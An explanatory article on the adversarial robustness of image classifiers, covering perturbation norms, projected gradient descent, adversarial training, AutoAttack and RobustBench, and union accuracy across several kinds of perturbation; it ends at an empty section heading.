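# Robustness of image classifiers to several kinds of perturbation, and what it does to optimised images and interpretability

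## How image perturbations are made, measured and resisted

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "container ship". Networks that classify ordinary photographs very well misclassify photographs that someone has deliberately changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still places neural networks far behind human vision in resisting such changes, after a decade of defences.

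Most of that work tested classifiers against one kind of perturbation at a time, but a classifier that resists one kind can fail badly on another. Training a classifier to resist perturbations also affects the images that researchers optimise to raise its score for a class. These images tend to show a recognisable object, and some researchers have hoped that such classifiers would be easier to interpret. Both the robustness and the side effects depend on how the perturbations are made and what counts as resisting them.

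### Images as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format with a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and classifiers usually take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If every number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity), each image is a point in a cube with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions.

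A classifier is a function from that cube to a list of scores, one per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The function is differentiable, so one can calculate how fast a score would rise or fall if any one number in the image increased slightly. The list of these derivatives, one for each number in the image, is the input gradient.

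A perturbation, δ, is a list of numbers, as long as the image x, that an attacker adds to x. The attack succeeds if the highest-scoring class at x + δ is no longer the correct one and the size of δ is within a budget, ε. The attacker must also keep x + δ inside the cube, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Researchers use the budget as a proxy for human judgement, choosing it small enough that a person should still see the original class, but the definition doesn't include a check that they do.

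Whether a perturbation δ counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Some studies also use ℓ0, the count of numbers that changed.

The choice of norm matters because the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 allow different perturbations, and neither set contains the other. The ℓ∞ budget is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between dark and full intensity in an 8-bit image, and an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in the image by that much at once. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and an ℓ1 size of about 96. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead change a single number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.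 For ℓ1, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses budgets of 2 and 4 on ordinary CIFAR classifiers. A budget of 4 allows an attacker to move four numbers from one extreme to the other, or all 3,072 by a third of an 8-bit step.

### Projected gradient descent

Random noise within these budgets is a poor way to fool a classifier. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the input gradient to choose the direction of the change.

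The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it, and computes the classifier's loss. This is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The attacker then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and makes a small step that raises the loss. Under ℓ∞, the attacker adds a fixed amount α to every number in the image whose derivative is positive and subtracts α where the derivative is negative. The size of each derivative doesn't matter, because ℓ∞ limits the change to each number separately.

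After the step the image may lie outside the permitted set, so the attacker projects it back: any number that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and any number below 0 or above 1 returns to that edge. Then the cycle begins again. In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss, f for the classifier and y for the correct class, each round replaces x by

Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)) ).

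Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if the total change δ is longer than ε, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. The number in a label such as PGD-100 is the number of steps. The one-step ℓ∞ version is called the fast gradient sign method.

A linear approximation shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. If the classifier were linear near the image, with gradient g, the best ℓ∞ attack would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, and a sum over 150,528 small terms can be large. Under ℓ2, the increase would be ε times the length of g. Under ℓ1, it would be ε times the largest absolute entry of g, so the best attack changes only one number. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed local linearity as an explanation of adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues list it alongside several competing explanations, including the idea that networks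 rely on patterns that predict the class but do not survive a perturbation.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class and raises its score instead. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that evaluators can also use a target only to guide the search, and count any resulting misclassification as a success.

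### Adversarial training

The defence that researchers have studied most puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea, and Madry and colleagues gave it its now standard PGD form in 2018. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

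The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and a few rounds of PGD solve it approximately. The outer minimum is the usual weight update, except that the network is trained on the perturbed image with the original label. Each update changes the network, so earlier perturbations become outdated and the attack has to be run again on each batch. Each PGD round needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with three rounds takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared human observers with four ImageNet classifiers trained with three rounds.

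Reducing the computation spent on the inner attack can cause a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained with the one-step attack at a budget of 12/255, that classified 80.23% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under a strong attack. Within the perturbation set, the network resisted only the particular step used in training. Whether the failure occurs can also depend on chance. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the unprotected fast method avoided it only about half the time.

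Even when adversarial training works, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate, and every comparison used a published figure for a standard model of essentially the same design. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, the gap was 7.6 points, but many of the comparisons used a standard model of only a related design.

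### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can try every change in 3,072 dimensions, so evaluators run attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure can be higher than the true robust accuracy on those test images, but never lower.

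*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the documentation of a public benchmark, includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 of them correctly with no attack and 29 under plain PGD. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduces this to 27, and adding a run of the same method with a different loss reduces it to 26. Changing only the attack therefore lowers the network's measured robust accuracy from 58% to 52%.

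The gap can be much wider. For one fast training method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks. The gap also varies between networks, so subtracting a standard correction would be unreliable. In results listed by Reznik and colleagues, a stronger attack lowers accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2% for a ResNet-101, but only from 63.9% to 62.3% for a Swin-L (an image transformer).

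Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and researchers have mostly preferred stronger networks without such a proof.

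Some defences raise measured robustness without removing the adversarial examples. If a defence makes the input gradient vanish or fills it with noise, PGD can't use the gradient to find them. This is called gradient masking. One network on the leaderboard keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes and the gradient gives little information about the output beyond each jump. The network scored 18.50% under the standard attacks. Evaluators then added many restarts of Square Attack, which tries changes to the image and checks the network's output scores without using gradients, and the figure fell to 7.40%.

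A second case is more instructive, I think it is fair to say, than its authors intended.

One defence added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network, and the combination scored 71.28%. Evaluators then made adversarial examples on the original network and fed them to the new one, which lowered its score to 64.20%. This is below the original network's 66.56%, so the added block produced no measurable gain in robustness.

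### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Weak tests of this kind were common when each team chose and tuned the attack on its own defence. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, removed that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of the self-adjusting PGD, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Including Square Attack gives some protection against masking. If it finds nothing that the gradient attacks missed, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, that is evidence, though not proof, that the gradients are reliable. According to the abstract of *RobustBench*, AutoAttack produced lower robustness figures than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large comparison.

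RobustBench turned the test into a public ranking. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers whose input gradients are generally non-zero and which classify without randomness or an optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. They also invite attacks designed against particular defences, and rank each classifier by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

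That last rule determines which CIFAR-10 model ranks first. On AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead with 75.28%. It is a network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its features. An attack that replaces that operation with a smoother one when computing the gradient reduces the score to 73.10%. The leader in the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table is therefore a WideResNet-94-16, at 73.71%, a large convolutional network whose training included 300 million synthetic images. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04%, and a standard network scores zero. The other rows below come from Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models, as of May 2026.

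| Dataset and budget | Best listed network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These are the best figures on the RobustBench list, but higher ones have been published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, far above anything on the list, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

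Testing at a single budget is also a weakness. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget ε and find that the curves of different classifiers cross, so which of two networks is more robust can depend on the budget. When they moved the budget away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

### More than one dimension of robustness

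A figure such as 73.71% measures resistance to one norm at one budget, and it may be a poor guide to any other kind of perturbation. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest setting of artificial fog. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three ℓ∞-robust networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but for a camera used in fog, accuracy in fog matters more than the average. Scionis and colleagues warn of a similar gap between norms, where a classifier may resist changes spread over the whole image and still be weak against changes to a few pixels. For a classifier meant to withstand several perturbation sets, researchers can report union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all of them.

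Robustness also depends on how many input values the attacker can change. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all of them, whereas an ℓ1 budget favours concentrating the change on a few. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* separates the total size of a change from its concentration by capping the change to each input value. With an ℓ1 budget of 4 and no cap beyond the full range, an attacker can use the whole budget on four values. At the tightest cap, 2/255, using the whole budget requires changing at least 510 values.

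Attacks also differ in how many outputs the attacker wants to control. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class gets the highest score, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong class to get it. An attacker could also try to set the scores of many classes at once. Each added requirement rules out perturbations that would otherwise have worked, so a classifier that fails against an untargeted attack may still resist a more demanding one.

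## Defining and testing robustness to several kinds of perturbation

An attacker who can choose between several kinds of perturbation needs only one of them to work on a given image. The classifier's accuracy against such an attacker therefore depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same images or on different ones, so measuring robust accuracy separately for each kind isn't enough to predict it.

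### Average, worst-type and union accuracy

When evaluators measure robust accuracy for each of several perturbation sets, average accuracy is the mean of the results and worst-type accuracy is the lowest result. Union accuracy is the fraction of images on which no attack from any set succeeds.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the average and the union as error rates. If R(f; S) is the share of inputs on which some change in the set S makes the classifier f wrong, then

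average error = [ R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ) ] / n

union error = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

They consider the union the more natural measure for security, because it corresponds to an attacker who picks the most damaging perturbation for each input. The average shows more directly how much gaining resistance to one type reduces resistance to another.

Union accuracy can never exceed worst-type accuracy, which can never exceed average accuracy, and union accuracy can be far below both. For example, if three attacks each fool the classifier on three of ten test images, accuracy is 70% under each attack. If no two attacks succeed on the same image, the classifier withstands all three on only one image, so union accuracy is 10%.

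| Images fooled by the ℓ∞ attack | By the ℓ2 attack | By the ℓ1 attack | Average and worst-type accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 70% | 10% |

The general lower limit on union accuracy is 100% minus the sum of the separate error rates, or zero if that is negative. The separate rates give only a range for union accuracy, so evaluators have to record which images each attack fooled to calculate it exactly.

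The three measures also give different results on real networks. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested a published CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ noise. It classified 53.01% of the images correctly under ℓ∞ attack and 18.51% under small rotations and shifts. Its average accuracy was therefore about 36% and its worst-type accuracy 18.51%, but its union accuracy was 10.55%. About 8% of the test images were classified correctly under every rotation and shift tested but misclassified under ℓ∞ noise.

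Average accuracy across perturbation types can be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts alone. Its average accuracy over those and ℓ∞ noise was 41.3%, but its union accuracy was zero because it classified no images correctly under the noise.

At the other extreme, nearly every image that failed under rotations and shifts also failed under noise in a network that Rowe and colleagues trained on both types. The network's accuracy was 50.66% under noise, 77.39% under rotations and shifts, and 49.86% when either type was allowed. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern in the networks they trained on several types, and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

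### How the three norm budgets overlap

Failures differ across the ℓp norms partly because of geometry. Scionis and colleagues test CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 8/255 (about 0.03) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets each allow different changes. Under the ℓ1 budget, an attacker can move twelve values across their whole range, enough to turn four black pixels white. Changing every value by 0.03, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, would require nearly eight times the ℓ1 budget.

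None of the three sets contains another, and every possible overlap between them occurs:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Largest change | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size | Within budget for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92 | ℓ∞ only |
| One value by 0.3, the rest by 0.007 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 22 | ℓ2 only |
| 12 values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |
| All values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.499 | 28 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
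| 400 values by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 12 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ2 and ℓ1 |
| All values by 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 12 | all three |

The last row is a change of about one step in an 8-bit image. The changes that fit within all three budgets are therefore mostly very faint, and a classifier could resist all of them and still fail under any of the norms.

### Each norm needs its own attack

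Measured union accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, like any robust accuracy estimated with attacks. It is easier to overestimate than robust accuracy on a single set, since a weak attack on any one of the sets can raise it.

In projected gradient descent under an ℓ1 budget, the step that raises the loss fastest for a given ℓ1 size changes only the input value with the largest derivative, so a hundred steps alter at most a hundred values. Tramèr and Boneh call this highly inefficient and propose a replacement, SLIDE. At each step, SLIDE selects the values whose derivatives are above a chosen percentile in absolute size and moves all of them by the same amount. It skips any value that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to go further, then projects the total change back into the ℓ1 budget.

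Even a strong gradient attack can fail under one norm while it works under another. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The network also seemed to resist gradient attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ2, though it wasn't trained against them. But attacks that use only the predicted class succeeded, and with all the attacks together, union accuracy over the three norms was 6.8%.

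The cause was in the first layer, where the network had learned filters that output zero until a pixel rises above the ℓ∞ budget used in training. An ℓ∞ attacker can't push a black pixel that far. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the derivative at a black pixel is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would have any effect. The network therefore masks gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, even though its gradients work well enough for ℓ∞ attacks. Checking for masking under one norm doesn't rule it out under the others.

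### Choosing one perturbation or combining several

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses only one type of perturbation per image. A real attacker could combine types, for example by rotating a picture slightly and then adding noise.

Tramèr and Boneh studied a limited form of this, the affine attack, in which the attacker splits one budget between two types of perturbation. For some fraction β between 0 and 1, the attacker uses β of the first type's full budget and 1 − β of the second's. At β = 0.5, the attacker could rotate the image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and add noise at half strength.

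Splitting the budget between two kinds of norm-bounded noise shouldn't help an attacker much. Suppose the classifier is linear and the correct class leads by a margin of 5. Let A be the most that ℓ∞ noise can lower the margin at its full budget, and B the most that ℓ1 noise can. In a linear classifier this fall is proportional to the budget, so an affine attack, which uses a fraction β of the ℓ∞ budget and 1 − β of the ℓ1 budget, lowers the margin by at most βA + (1 − β)B. That is never more than the larger of A and B. If A is 4 and B is 3, the attacker fails whether they split the budget or use only one kind of noise. An attacker with both budgets in full would lower the margin by up to 7 and succeed. Tramèr and Boneh prove that splitting gives no advantage over choosing one kind of noise for linear classifiers, and extend the result to any classifier that is linear throughout the permitted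 region around each image.

The argument doesn't hold for rotations and shifts, because their effect isn't proportional to their size. Rotating an image by half the allowed angle may move an edge off the pixels that a classifier relies on, just as the full rotation would, and the attacker still has half the noise budget left. Tramèr and Boneh prove, for linear classifiers in a simplified data model, that an affine combination of ℓ∞ noise and movement is strictly stronger than a choice between them.

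Rowe and colleagues consider the split budget an unreasonable limit on the attacker. In their full composition, the attacker applies any permitted rotation and shift, then adds ℓ∞ noise up to the full ε to the transformed picture. They point out that people can't tell a rotated picture from the same picture with the noise added. If a budget stands in for human judgement, that is a good reason to allow both in full, because the object stays recognisable even when they are combined.

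Their attack first tries a grid of 300 transformations, combining twelve angles with five shifts in each direction. It then runs a strong ℓ∞ attack on the image produced by the most damaging one. The measured accuracy under composition can be higher than the true accuracy, because a less damaging transformation might have left the image more vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack.

Each result in the table is for a network whose training included both perturbation types listed in its row. The networks, budgets and attacks differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

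| Study and dataset | Perturbations | Combination | Union accuracy | Accuracy under combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | affine | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | affine | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | affine | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Rowe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | full | 49.86% | 14.25% |
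| Rowe and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | full | 91.25% | 44.52% |

Tramèr and Boneh take the top row to show that affine attacks on two norms are no stronger than choosing one norm or the other. Accuracy still falls slightly, by 3.1 points or 31 of their 1,000 test images, as one might expect from a network that is only approximately linear around its images. The drops for rotation are larger, and under full composition the CIFAR-10 network loses more than two thirds of its union accuracy.

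These networks are from 2019 and 2022, and their absolute scores are out of date. Regardless of those scores, resistance to each of two perturbations, or even to their union, doesn't imply resistance to both at once. Rowe and colleagues also prove a strong version of this for a simplified problem with one highly informative input and many weakly informative ones. Without an attack, a linear classifier can classify more than 99% of cases correctly. If the attacker can add enough noise to reverse the weak inputs on average, and can also move the informative input to any of an eighth of the positions, no linear classifier does better than random guessing. The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, and a network that Rowe and colleagues trained on a mixture including composed perturbations kept 35.33% accuracy under composition on CIFAR-10.

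### Perturbations that no norm describes

Rotations and shifts show the limits of norms as a measure of visible change. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel across the stripes changes every pixel value by 1. This is the largest change possible under any norm, but a person sees the same stripes.

Weather, blur and compression raise the same difficulty. One can calculate the ℓ∞ size of a particular snowfall, but a budget of that size would be useless as a definition of harmless change. A snowflake that turns a black pixel white changes its three colour values from 0 to 1, so its ℓ∞ size is 1. A budget of 0.5 is enough for an attacker to turn any photograph uniform grey, so a budget that allows the snowflake also allows the object to be removed completely.

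Researchers therefore define such perturbations by the procedure that produces them. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published a widely used collection called common corruptions, which contains simulated noise, blur, weather and digital damage at graded strengths. An evaluator applies the procedure to every test image and counts how many the classifier labels correctly.

Corruption accuracy measures how well a classifier does under typical damage, since evaluators don't search for the particular pattern of snow that would fool it on a given photograph. Robust accuracy under a norm measures how well it does under the worst damage within a set limit. Evaluators can still include both kinds of test in a union accuracy by counting an image only if the classifier gets every corrupted and every attacked version right. Rotations and translations can be tested on either typical or worst cases.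 In the studies above, evaluators searched for the worst ones, which is feasible because only three numbers vary.

A classifier's success also varies with the type of corruption, as it does with the type of norm-bounded attack. Tramèr and Boneh note that no single classifier was the most accurate under all corruptions in the tests other researchers had run by 2019.

### Measuring the smallest change that works

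Evaluators have to pick a budget for each perturbation type, but minimum-norm evaluation lets them do so after running the attack. A standard attack searches for an adversarial example within a fixed budget ε, whereas a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and records its size for each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose recorded perturbation is larger than that budget, so one run gives the entire curve of robust accuracy against budget.

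Scionis and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent to this task. Their version uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong class and starts with that distance as its search radius. When the attack finds an adversarial example, it reduces the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far; otherwise it enlarges the radius. The final size may be larger than the true minimum, so the curve is again an upper bound.

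No single attack finds the smallest change on every image. Scionis and colleagues therefore built combinations from a pool of seven attacks, with restarts from random points and searches aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. They measured computation as the number of forward and backward passes through the network. Their procedure starts with no passes allocated and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack improves the estimate most per additional pass. They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

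With 12,000 passes and the usual budgets, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 new networks under ℓ2, where it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. It was at least as strong on ten networks under ℓ1, but on only five under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The method's main advantage is therefore that it gives the full curve, rather than that it is stronger at the usual ℓ∞ budget. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

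The recorded sizes would also make union accuracy easy to calculate. If evaluators attack the same images under each norm, an image survives a union of three budgets when its smallest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial perturbations all exceed their budgets. Evaluators could then change the budgets without running another attack. Scionis and colleagues don't report union accuracy, but their results for individual norms give an upper bound on it.

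### How networks do on norms they were not trained for

The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 networks at the three usual budgets. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Training perturbation | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Average | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 42.4% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18, same team) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |
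| ℓ∞ (a stronger network) | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 10.4% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| all three norms | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |

The stronger ℓ∞ network and the ℓ1 network have almost the same average accuracy, but the ℓ∞ network's worst-type accuracy is less than a third of the ℓ1 network's. The ℓ∞ network's union accuracy can't be higher than 10.4%, although a ranking by ℓ∞ accuracy alone would put it near the top.

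The pool contains twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained only for ℓ∞ robustness. One failed on every image under all three norms. The other eleven averaged 60.7% accuracy under ℓ∞, 64.8% under ℓ2 and 9.6% under ℓ1. At these perturbation budgets, robustness from ℓ∞ training transfers well to ℓ2 but hardly at all to ℓ1.

The network trained on all three norms has a lower worst-type accuracy than the ResNet-18 trained for ℓ2 alone. The two networks were trained with different methods, one of them from 2020, so the comparison doesn't show that training on several norms is counterproductive. But evaluators can't assume that a network is robust to several kinds of perturbation just because its designer intended it to be.

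Which norm is hardest also depends on the chosen budgets, so a claim that ℓ∞-trained networks are weakest against ℓ1 changes is incomplete without them. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained for ℓ∞, with budgets of 40 for ℓ1 and 3 for ℓ2. All ten did worse under ℓ2 than under ℓ1, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result for ℓ∞ training. One network's accuracy was 15.5% under ℓ2, 32.0% under ℓ1 and 54.1% under ℓ∞.

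Scionis and colleagues compare networks without choosing a budget by taking the area under each network's curve. They divide this by the area for an imaginary network that resists each image's perturbation as well as the best real network in the pool. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first of 20 on this index under ℓ∞ ranks 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. On ImageNet the ranking changes less between norms, and the same three networks are near the top under every norm, including ℓ0.

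### An unclear figure of 23.5 points

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a much smaller loss for ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Their average accuracy over norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞, and their worst-norm accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The average and worst-norm accuracies therefore differ by 11.2 points, but Talluri's abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points.

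The figure of 23.5 has other problems. The ℓ∞ accuracies come from the leaderboard, where evaluators had used AutoAttack. For the other norms Talluri lists fewer and different attacks, two for ℓ2 and one for ℓ1. He also lists four ℓ1 budgets, from 1 to 10, without saying which produced the drop. He gives no table of accuracy by network and norm, and he reports the same 23.5 points both as the mean over ten networks and as the loss for one leading network. The worst case is the lowest accuracy for any norm, so a union accuracy over the same attacks can only be equal or lower.

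The ten ℓ∞ accuracies average about 63.6%, which implies a worst-norm accuracy of roughly 40%. That is about four times the 9.6% that similar networks in the Scionis pool reached under ℓ1. A smaller budget or a weaker attack could explain the difference, but Talluri doesn't give enough detail to tell which. His result agrees in direction with the better documented tests, but its size is not a reliable estimate of how much robustness a network loses under other norms.

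### Adding common corruptions to the test

Neither of these 2026 studies gives results for blur or weather. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers both in an experiment on fine-tuning, which means further training of a network already trained on another dataset. The experiment combines 40 pretrained networks, two training objectives and three amounts of fine-tuning on each of six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 classifiers.

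All the fine-tuning used ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 4/255. The researchers then measured accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and under eleven common corruptions, including snow, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The ℓ∞ test used the same budget as training, so only the ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruption tests used new kinds of perturbation.

The best combination was a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Base, with ordinary supervised pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The researchers fine-tuned all its weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, with an objective called TRADES. This objective takes the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for predictions that differ between the clean and perturbed versions of an image. The accuracies over six datasets and five test conditions add up to 19.79 out of 30,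 a mean of 66%. The best mean was about 41% with only five epochs of fine-tuning, and about 43% with all but the last layer frozen. Networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places in both of these two settings, but the best of them came ninth when all weights were fine-tuned for 50 epochs.

On two of the six datasets, one of common objects and one of satellite photographs, the best classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy in every condition. These results are encouraging, but they don't determine union accuracy. If a classifier scored exactly 80% under each of four kinds of perturbation, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

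The researchers also tested whether classifiers that do well in one condition do well in the others. They ranked the classifiers in each condition and calculated the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. With full fine-tuning, the correlation averaged 0.795 over all pairs of conditions. It was 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones. The average uses absolute values, so opposite rankings would count as agreement, and it includes clean accuracy, which tends to affect every other score. It still suggests that, among classifiers trained on the same perturbation, a good result on one type of perturbation is fair evidence of a good ranking on others.

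However, a network's rank relative to other networks is a weaker property than robustness. Even if the eleven ℓ∞ networks in the CIFAR-10 pool had ranked in exactly the same order under ℓ1 as under ℓ∞, they would still have lost about 51 points on average.

### What a fixed list leaves open

Adding a type of perturbation to a test can never raise union accuracy, so the union accuracy for one list of perturbations is an upper limit for any list that extends it. The lower limit for the longer list is zero, unless something is known about how the new perturbations relate to the old ones.

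The safest inference is that robustness to one set of perturbations implies robustness to any set contained in it. Any change with an ℓ1 size of 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, so true robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a lower bound on robust accuracy under an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, even if nobody has tested the ℓ1 budget. This bound doesn't extend to an ℓ1 budget of 12, where the accuracy of the second ResNet-18 in the table falls from 77.1% to 43.6%. Robustness to separate perturbations also doesn't guarantee robustness to their combinations. In the experiment by Rowe and colleagues, training and the union test both included noise and rotation, but accuracy still fell from 49.86% to 14.25% when the attacker used them together.

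Testing against a longer list of perturbations doesn't fully solve the problem, and the results depend on which perturbations are included. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst of these 180 options, the networks did worse than random guessing. This result reflects both the networks' weaknesses and the evaluators' choice of maximum attack strength. If the list includes changes that would also confuse people, we learn little about the classifier from its failure on them.

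Unless an unlisted perturbation is contained in a listed one, any conclusion about it has to rest on its resemblance to those on the list, and the evidence that resemblance is a good guide is mixed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites one earlier study in which robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data, and a later one in which the correlation grew considerably once the researchers used a broad range of corruptions. A network that does well on eleven artificial corruptions is thus more likely to do well on photographs taken in the rain than one that does badly, but its accuracy on those photographs still has to be measured.

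## Why resistance to one perturbation can cost resistance to another

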